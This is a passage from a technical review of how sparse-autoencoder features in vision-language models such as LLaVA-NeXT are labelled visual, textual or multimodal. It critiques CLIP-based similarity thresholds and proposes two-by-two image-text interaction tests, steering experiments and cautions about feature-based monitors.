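Lanza and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.8 to balance coverage and consistency of meaning. No human judgement or other outside standard supports 0.8 over 0.75 or 0.85, and the count changes tenfold across the range they tried. The count can't exceed 249, or 5 per cent of the features studied, at any threshold.

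Researchers also dispute whether CLIP's similarities between two texts are reliable at all. CLIP's training compares images with texts but never compares two texts. In *Cross the Gap*, Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) argue that two captions can therefore be equally close to the same photograph without being close to each other. They tested this by adjusting artificial image patches until CLIP's image network produced an embedding close to that of a given text. Searching a collection of texts with this new embedding worked better than searching with the text's own embedding. *IsoCLIP* (2026) makes the same criticism of both image-to-image and text-to-text comparison.

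Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reject the argument. A single photograph doesn't fix the distance between two captions, but CLIP trains on a great many photographs. They show that the similarities between a d-dimensional image embedding and d suitable texts completely determine the embedding, and therefore the similarity between any two images. The same algebra works with images and texts swapped. In their experiments, CLIP was also better at finding pictures of the same animal among cats and dogs (87.1 per cent average precision) than two DINO models, which learn from images alone (81.8 and 84.3). These experiments only compare images with images, so they don't directly support CLIP's comparisons of text with text.

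Even if Herzog and Wang are right, the threshold is subject to the same kind of ambiguity that they blame for the cat and dog errors. A picture of a cat and a picture of a dog may be alike in everything except the animal. Similarly, the descriptions "a kayak on a river" and "a bridge over a river" share the river, the length and the grammar, and a single cosine similarity mixes all of these. CLIP's text embeddings also occupy a narrow cone, which raises the similarity of unrelated phrases. Requiring the same result from ALIGN is a sensible precaution, but ALIGN also learned by matching images with texts, so it may share the weakness.

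The 0.8 threshold would be easier to interpret with a simple control: pairing each feature's visual description with a different feature's textual description and counting how often the pairs exceed the threshold. If 2 per cent of these mismatched pairs did, the 132 would be impressive, but if 30 per cent did, it would be hard to conclude much about them.

### Working through the rule with breakfast, kayaks and danger

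The rule works best for the breakfast-food feature. Its pictures and words have the same meaning, so the two descriptions agree, as one would expect of a shared concept.

The rule does worse with features like those Lanza and colleagues describe in their introduction, where the image and the text contribute different things. For a feature that fires on kayak patches and on words about danger, the explainer would write "kayaks" and "safety precautions", and both descriptions would be right. If their similarity is 0.6, the rule wrongly labels the feature visual or textual, depending on which description fits better. This error becomes more likely as the difference between the two contributions becomes clearer.

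A stricter joint concept can't reach the similarity test. Suppose a feature fires only when a picture of a kayaker comes with a question about danger. Because LLaVA-NeXT uses causal attention and normally receives the image first, this feature can fire only at text positions, never at image patches. The explainer therefore has no images to describe, and the feature is counted among the 2,291 textual ones with a name such as "safety precautions". The second query does include the photographs, but its instructions say that "Images should not be considered in your analysis" and later allow the explainer to use them for reference only if absolutely necessary, so an explainer that followed them would leave out the kayak.

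The kayaking feature that Lanza and colleagues give as an example of a multimodal concept is harder to judge. Many of its words match the pictures, but "ensure" does not. The breakfast feature similarly fires on "and", "like", "using" and "can" among the food words. None of these words means kayaking or breakfast, so the feature must be responding to context, either the earlier words of the answer or the picture, which affects the text positions through attention. If it is the picture, the feature could be purely visual in its source. It would fire on patches with a kayak and then on assorted words in the answer, the explainer would label both "kayaking", and the rule would classify the feature as multimodal.

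The two descriptions can also agree for a reason unrelated to the feature, because each query includes both modalities. If the same kayaking samples are in both top fives, the explainer receives kayak photographs and text about kayaking in both queries, and it might write "kayaking" whichever patches and tokens are highlighted. Highlighting random patches and tokens in the same samples would show how often this happens.

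Xu and colleagues sorted neurons by their activations instead of by descriptions. They studied all 352,256 neurons in the feed-forward layers of the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.5, using 23,000 images with detailed descriptions. For each neuron, they took the 50 samples with the strongest response and rescaled the activations to run from 0 to 10. They counted a sample as visually activated if more than four image tokens had activations above 2, and as textually activated if more than two text tokens had activations above 3. They classified a neuron as multimodal if it met both conditions in most of its samples.

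By this rule, 14.2 per cent of the neurons were textual in more than 80 per cent of their samples, 5.4 per cent were visual and 5.5 per cent multimodal. A further 5.7 per cent responded weakly to both modalities, and the remaining 69 per cent or so had no clear type. Lanza and colleagues also found more textual features than visual ones, but the percentages are not otherwise comparable because they classified SAE features rather than neurons, and the two studies used different models and rules.

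The rules disagree about some of the cases above, and neither can pick out a joint concept.

| What the feature fires on | Kind | Rule of Lanza and colleagues | Rule of Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast in pictures and breakfast words | Shared concept | Multimodal | Multimodal |
| Kayak patches and words about danger | Responds to both inputs, with different meanings | Visual or textual | Multimodal, if both occur in the same samples |
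| Words about danger, only when the picture shows a kayak | Joint concept | Textual | Textual |
| Kayak patches, and any words that follow a picture of a kayak | Visual feature | Multimodal | Multimodal |

Because Lanza and colleagues' rule compares meanings, it is better than Xu and colleagues' rule at excluding features with two unrelated meanings, but worse at finding features that respond to different things in the two modalities. In both studies the text describes or discusses the picture, so almost every strong example has matching content in the two, such as a kayak in the image and kayaking in the text. The third and fourth rows differ from a plain textual feature and a shared concept only in samples where the picture and the text don't match, and the datasets contain few of those.

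### Whether the proportions hold elsewhere

Lanza and colleagues repeated the procedure for only the first 1,000 features on questions about COCO photographs, to check whether the results depend on the dataset.

| Dataset | Textual | Visual | Multimodal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 639 | 85 | 19 | 743 |
| COCO | 537 | 57 | 9 | 603 |

Textual features are again by far the most common and multimodal ones the rarest. The number of multimodal features fell from 19 to 9 on COCO, but with counts this small, some of the drop could be chance. The totals also don't show whether the same features kept their labels, since anywhere from none to all of the nine could be among the 19. Lanza and colleagues compared the descriptions from the two datasets using CLIP and ALIGN, which would help to answer this, but the table prints feature counts (639, 85, 537 and 57) where the similarities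 should be.

The first 1,000 features also differ from the other 4,000 in the main experiment. On LLaVA-NeXT data, 64 per cent of the first 1,000 were textual, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. An SAE's features normally have no meaningful order, so the two groups should be similar, and a 23-point gap between groups this large is not due to chance. The repeat may have used slightly different settings, or this SAE's numbering may not be arbitrary. Either way, the first 5,000 features may not be representative of the other 126,000.

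The proportions probably also change with the layer. Xu and colleagues found that multimodal neurons were more common in late layers, and visual and textual neurons in early and middle layers, which is consistent with the ratings in *Line of Sight*. Layer 24 of 32 is fairly late, so an SAE trained on an earlier layer might well have fewer than 132 multimodal features among its first 5,000.

### The missing comparison with the image-only labels

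Lanza and colleagues motivate their method by saying that concepts that integrate image and text can be misclassified. The baseline labels 1,391 features as visual and the new method labels only 470 as visual, so the two methods disagree on at least 921 (66 per cent) of the baseline's visual labels.

That figure is not an error rate for image-only analysis. Some of the 921 features may now be labelled textual or multimodal, and the rest have no label. All 921 could even be among the 2,107 unlabelled features, in which case the new method didn't reclassify any feature from visual to textual or multimodal. A table comparing the old and new labels for the same 5,000 features would show how many were reclassified and how many lost their label, and Lanza and colleagues must have had the data to make it.

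Such a table would still only compare two automated procedures. LLaVA-72B writes the descriptions in both, and CLIP judges them. LLaVA's image network is itself a version of CLIP, so if CLIP is insensitive to some property of a picture, the model, the explainer and the judge might all miss it. No feature in the study has a known correct label that could be used to check the others.

Lanza and colleagues acknowledge that using only one SAE and one explainer limits their study. They asked for short descriptions, partly because CLIP and ALIGN handle short and medium-length texts better, and accept that this may have reduced variety and detail. They also say that their feature-steering experiment does not establish causation.

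The study shows that one feature of this SAE can have top images and top texts that a model describes in nearly the same words, and that there are more than one or two such features. The 132 features are good candidates for shared concepts, and the 23 that pass at 0.9 are better ones. The study also shows that a second description can suggest further inputs to test. From the pictures alone, a researcher could have named the breakfast feature correctly but would have had no reason to try it on the word "bacon".

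## Testing a label by changing the image or the text

One feature in the SAE of Zhang and colleagues fires on pictures of canoes and kayaks. When they asked LLaVA for a story about Alice and Bob, the model set it in a cosy living room. When they repeated the request with this feature held at a high value, the model wrote about Alice and Bob paddling. The experiment shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but it doesn't show what normally makes the feature fire, because the researchers set its value themselves.

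### Causes and effects of a feature

A label such as "visual" or "joint" is a claim about which inputs change a feature's activation. Steering and ablation, in which a researcher switches a feature off, measure the feature's effects. They cannot test a label about modality because they replace the activation that the inputs would have produced.

The inputs that activate a feature are also a poor guide to its effects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each feature of a language model two scores, both based on the words that the feature's direction makes most likely. The input score measures how well those words match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match the feature's effect on what the model writes. Features with high output scores steered the model much better, while those with high input scores were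 relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly found that choosing features by how closely their activations track a behaviour is not the best way to find features that can change that behaviour.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a philosophy feature whose name matched when it fired better than it matched the feature's effect. Strengthening this feature alone added no philosophical vocabulary to any of 45 texts on subjects such as recipes and engines, while strengthening it together with two related features added some to 32 of 36. With a stricter control, the combination was only 1.6 times as effective as the single feature, so the single feature had a weak effect rather than none.

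*Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a VLM, using drawings that people can see as either a young or an old woman. For seven of the eight drawings, SAE features for both readings were active in CLIP's image network. Steering towards either reading changed how the captions described the hair and hat, but no caption called the woman young or old at any strength tested. For pictures with hidden faces, steering worked in one direction, raising the share of captions with one reading from 30 to 60 per cent.

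### Running all four combinations

To test what makes a feature fire, a researcher can fill in the two-by-two table directly:

1. Choose two images that differ in one respect and two texts that differ in one respect, using the feature's current label and top examples as a guide.
2. Run the model on all four combinations.
3. Read the feature at the same token position each time. In a causal model, this position has to come after both the image and the words that differ.
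4. Compute the interaction.
5. Repeat with many other sets of images and texts.

The token at the chosen position should also be the same in every run. If the model writes "yes" in one run and "no" in another, a feature read at the answer may be responding to the word. It is safer to read the feature at the question mark, which stays in the same position if the texts have equal numbers of tokens.

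Suppose the images show a person kayaking and a person fishing from the bank of the same river. The questions are "Is this person in danger?" and "Is this person in uniform?" A feature read at the question mark gives these activations, which are invented:

| | Asked about uniform | Asked about danger |
|---|---|---|
| Person fishing | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Person kayaking | 0.6 | 5.8 |

The label depends on how much of this table the researcher fills in.

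| Inspection | Invented activations | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Both photographs, always asked about uniform | 0.2 and 0.6 | No concept |
| Both photographs, always asked about danger | 0.4 and 5.8 | Visual: kayaking |
| Both questions, always about the kayaker | 0.6 and 5.8 | Textual: danger |
| All four combinations | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 5.8 | Joint: a question about danger to a kayaker |

The interaction is 5.8 − 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 5.0, nearly as large as the strongest activation, because neither the kayak nor the question activates the feature much on its own.

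The result from one set could be due to the particular two photographs used. Suppose 40 sets give an average interaction of 4.6 with a standard deviation of 1.9 (also invented). The standard error is 1.9/√40 = 0.3, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4.0 to 5.2. The sets need different questions as well as different photographs, because if every set used the same wording, the results could still show only that the feature responds to the word "danger".

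The average can hide an interaction if the researcher defines "present" inconsistently. For a feature that detects whether a caption gives a car's colour correctly, the interaction is positive if "present" means red in both the image and the text, but negative if it means red in the image and blue in the text. Mixing the two definitions could give an average of zero even though the feature depends strongly on the combination of image and text.

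Even a reliable interaction supports only part of the label. The feature might fire for questions about danger to anyone doing an outdoor sport, so the next sets should replace the kayaker with a climber and a cyclist. The same runs can test every feature in the SAE, but a test at the 5 per cent significance level will flag about 50 of every 1,000 features that have no interaction. Any feature flagged this way needs to be confirmed on new images and texts.

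### Choices that can change the result

The simplest image without a kayak is a blank one, but it also removes the person, the river and everything else in the photograph, so any of these could explain a difference in the results. A realistic swap changes less of the photograph and so leaves fewer possible explanations.

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) found that realistic swaps and random noise added to the image gave different results. The feed-forward steps in the middle layers appeared important to the model's answer when the researchers used swaps, but only the last feed-forward steps did when they used noise. They consider the swaps more reliable, partly because other studies find that middle layers matter, and partly because images edited by a generative model gave results much like those from their photograph pairs. Nobody has independently established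 which steps matter, but at least one of the two methods must be misleading.

Realistic swaps have faults too. Photographs of a kayaker and an angler may differ in lighting or background, and generative editing can add errors such as extra fingers. *VLTest* (2026), a method for finding inputs on which VLMs fail, alters images by encoding and decoding them with another network. This step alone can change colours, counts or lettering, so *VLTest* also puts the original image through it. Any resulting damage is then present in all four combinations.

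The feature has only one value at the question mark. If a researcher summarizes many positions, using the average or the highest value can change the interaction. Suppose there are ten positions, and the kayak raises the feature by 3 at one while danger raises it by 3 at another. With neither, the kayak alone, danger alone and both, the averages are 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, which gives no interaction. The highest values are 0, 3, 3 and 3, which gives an interaction of −3 even though the two effects occur at different positions.

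*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) uses a compromise, the square root of the average squared value. If a feature fires at 60 on only one of 576 patches, this gives 2.5, while the average is 0.1. If a feature fires at 3 on half the patches, it gives 2.1, while the average is 1.5. Strong responses on a few patches count for more than they would in an average. The method uses the values before ReLU and TopK, so a feature still counts at positions where the SAE didn't select it. But squaring removes the sign, so a raw value of −2 counts as much as 2. Keeping the signs would be better for testing a label.

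Recording a feature's value both before and after the SAE's threshold is useful because ReLU and TopK can create an interaction on their own. The value before the threshold is better evidence about the model, while the value after it is what anyone using the SAE as a detector will get. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes JumpReLU, an alternative to TopK that gives each feature its own threshold. This removes the competition between features, but the threshold can still make a simple sum look like a feature that requires both inputs.

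The least familiar combinations of image and text are the hardest to interpret. If a photograph shows an empty living room and the question is "Is the kayaker in danger?", the question contains a false assumption, and a feature that fires may be responding to the mismatch rather than to the word "danger". *Dr. No* (2026) gives reason to expect such features. It looks for SAE features associated with declining to answer and uses them to make a VLM refuse questions that the image doesn't support. "Is this person in danger?" avoids the problem because it makes sense for both the kayaker and the angler. When an odd pairing is unavoidable, the researcher can add equally odd pairings that involve neither kayaks nor danger. If the feature also fires on those, it is probably responding to the oddness.

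### Experiments that come close

Golovanevsky and colleagues used image pairs that differ in one property, such as a puppy and a goat each lying on grass, and asked the model to choose between two answers. To change the text, they replaced both answer options with wrong options of the same token length. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and BLIP, a VLM with cross-attention layers. The questions came from three datasets, covering objects and actions, the states of objects, and facial expressions.

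They used activation patching on the attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. They ran the model on each changed input with one head's activation restored from the original run, then measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the original answer. They called a head important if restoring its activation had an effect more than two standard deviations above the average across the tasks.

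| Model | Important only when the image changed | Important only when the text changed | Important in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| BLIP | 1 | 1 | 1 |

They call the last group multimodal heads, but they never changed the image and the text together. Suppose a head's contribution to the answer is 6 with both original inputs and 3 when either one changes. The interaction is 6 − 3 − 3 plus the unmeasured contribution when both change. If that contribution is 0, the interaction is 0 and the head only adds the two effects, but if it is 3, the interaction is 3.

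These heads also may not represent any particular concept. In LLaVA, all seven spread attention away from a few uninformative patches that otherwise receive much of it, which would help with almost any question about any picture. BLIP's one multimodal head is closer to what people usually mean by a multimodal concept, because it connects a word such as "puppy" to the image patches that show a puppy.

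Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, asked whether a model uses the same components when the same information arrives as an image or as text. They wrote image and text versions of five tasks: counting objects, arithmetic, finding an object's colour from its position, recalling facts and judging sentiment. In the counting task, for example, the model received either a picture of several objects or a list of their names, and had to say how many were bananas.

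For each task, they looked for the smallest set of attention heads and neurons in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B that preserved over 80 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer when everything else took its activations from a different prompt. The image versions needed about 15 per cent of the components and the text versions 7 per cent, counting each component separately at each position. Overlap between the two sets averaged 18 per cent, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 100 is complete overlap. It was close to zero at the positions that held the picture or the list. It was 12 per cent at the question positions, although the words there were the same in both versions, and 38 per cent at the last position, just before the answer.

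Nikankin and colleagues also swapped parts of the sets between the two versions, to test whether low overlap meant that the model solved them in different ways. Swapping the components at the question positions or at the last position preserved most of the performance. Swapping the components that process the picture or the list did no better than using random ones. The model apparently has different components that do much the same work on the question. A researcher who found one of them important only for images could easily call it visual and overlook its counterpart for text, as with paired features.

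This experiment covers the cases in the two-by-two table where the information is in the image alone or in the text alone, but not the case where it is in both. Without that case, the experiment could not distinguish a shared concept from a mismatch detector, even if the researchers had recorded activations.

*VLTest* appears to have the closest design from 2026. It takes a question that a model answers wrongly only when both the image and the text change, and runs the model on the original pair, on each change separately, and on both changes together. It then applies the interaction formula to the model's output scores. This distinguishes a real interaction from two small effects that add up to enough to change the answer. The same four runs would work for a single SAE feature if the researcher recorded its activation instead of the output scores.

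### Changing a feature and measuring the output

A feature's effect on the output is also useful to know, but it isn't evidence about the feature's modality. In the GPT-J captioning model, Schwettmann and colleagues switched off neurons in order of their estimated contribution to a word in the caption. Switching off the top 6,400 reduced the word's probability by 80 per cent on average, while switching off 6,400 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it.

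GPT-J has about 459,000 such neurons, so the top 6,400 are 1.4 per cent of the total. That is a small share, but it provides little evidence about any individual neuron. The researchers also selected the neurons partly by their expected effect on that same word, so the result mainly confirms that the estimate works. The evidence about concepts would be stronger if the probability of "horse" fell sharply while that of "grass" in the same caption stayed high.

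The effect of an intervention can also depend on the layer. *Sparse Circuits of Vision Language Alignment* (Shu and Li, 2026) introduced the Joint Sparse Autoencoder, which breaks image and text activations down into a common set of features. In LLaVA, Shu and Li found pairs of image and text neurons whose activations were highly correlated and grouped them into circuits for concepts such as food and animals. After intervening on the circuits in both directions, they report that those in early layers are necessary for connecting the image to its meaning, while those in later layers are increasingly sufficient to steer what the model writes.

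A circuit is necessary if suppressing it removes the concept, and sufficient if activating it produces the concept. It makes sense that necessity and sufficiency would vary differently with depth. Later layers build on earlier ones, so suppressing the food concept in an early layer could keep the information from all the layers after it. By a late layer, the information may already have reached other positions, so suppressing one circuit removes less, but adding the food concept there affects the next word almost directly. Suppression alone might therefore lead a researcher to dismiss the late circuits, and activation alone the early ones.

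*Through the LENS* (2026) also found that the best directions for steering LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL depended on layer depth. In early layers, directions found mostly in image activations steered better than those found mostly in text activations in five of six conditions. In middle layers, the text directions steered better in five of six. The paper does not establish why. A failed steering attempt shows little about a feature, because the steering method may be poor. When people rated the outputs on a three-point scale that combined relevance and fluency, the paper's best method had a median score of 1.64, compared with 1.43 for prompting the model and 0.31 for an SAE-based method.

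Lanza and colleagues steered LLaVA-NeXT with three features, one they had classified as textual, one as visual and one as multimodal. They held each feature at 60, nearly 20 times the average activation, and asked the model to "Tell me a story about a person", once with an image and once without. In the six stories, steering generally had a larger effect when there was an image, and the multimodal feature seemed to have the largest effect. They describe this only as a correlation.

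They are too cautious in one respect. Forcing a feature to a value is an intervention, so if the story changes while everything else stays the same, including any randomness in the choice of words, the forced value caused the change. The comparison between modalities is much weaker because it uses only one feature of each kind, and any difference could be particular to those two features rather than due to modality. The value of 60 may also be more extreme for some features than for others. It is 20 times the usual strength of a feature that normally fires at 3, but 5 times that of a feature that normally fires at 12.

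The changes may have been larger with an image because the researchers forced the feature at the image positions as well as the text positions, which would have given it hundreds of extra places to act. Forcing it only at the text positions in both versions would test this. A larger study could use perhaps 50 features of each kind, many prompts, and several strengths scaled to each feature's normal range. That would show whether features labelled multimodal have larger effects, although it wouldn't show that the labels are right.

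### What a wrong label costs

Suppose an operator uses the feature from the invented example to detect when users ask about danger to a kayaker. If the feature is labelled "visual: kayaking", the operator might build a monitor that reads it only at the image positions. In a causal model with the image first, the question can't affect those positions, so the monitor would never detect the combination. If the label is "textual: danger", the operator might save computation by running the monitor on the question without the photograph, and it would miss the same cases.

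Replacing the feature with a purely visual one catches those cases but creates false alarms. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 requests include a photograph of a kayaker, and 30 of those ask about danger. A monitor for kayaks would flag all 300, and 270 of the flags would be wrong. A monitor for rooftops would be even less useful for catching the photograph of a rooftop with a remark about falling, since most photographs of rooftops are harmless.

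Edits to the model have the same problem. Switching off the invented feature to stop the model from mentioning kayaks would leave its descriptions of kayaks almost unchanged, because the feature barely fires unless the user asks about safety. But it could weaken the model's answers about whether the kayaker is safe, and an operator who tested the edit only by asking for descriptions could easily miss this.

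An edit that ignores the question can still work when its goal doesn't depend on the question. *SAVE* (2025) strengthens features associated with visual information so that a VLM describes fewer objects that aren't in the picture. Compared with the unedited models, this improved one measure of such errors by about 10 percentage points for LLaVA-1.6, 5 for LLaVA-NeXT and 20 for Qwen2-VL. *NeuronEye* (2026) criticises edits of this type for applying the same features whatever the user asks. Its method groups visual features by concept, uses the question to choose the relevant groups, and activates them only in certain patches. The features can stay visual in this design because the question is used to choose which ones to activate.

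Refusing to answer is a harder case because it depends on whether the image supports the question. Strengthening a refusal feature for every request would prevent some unsupported answers but also block correct ones. *Dr. No* therefore measures both how many unsupported questions the edited model refuses and how many correct answers it keeps.
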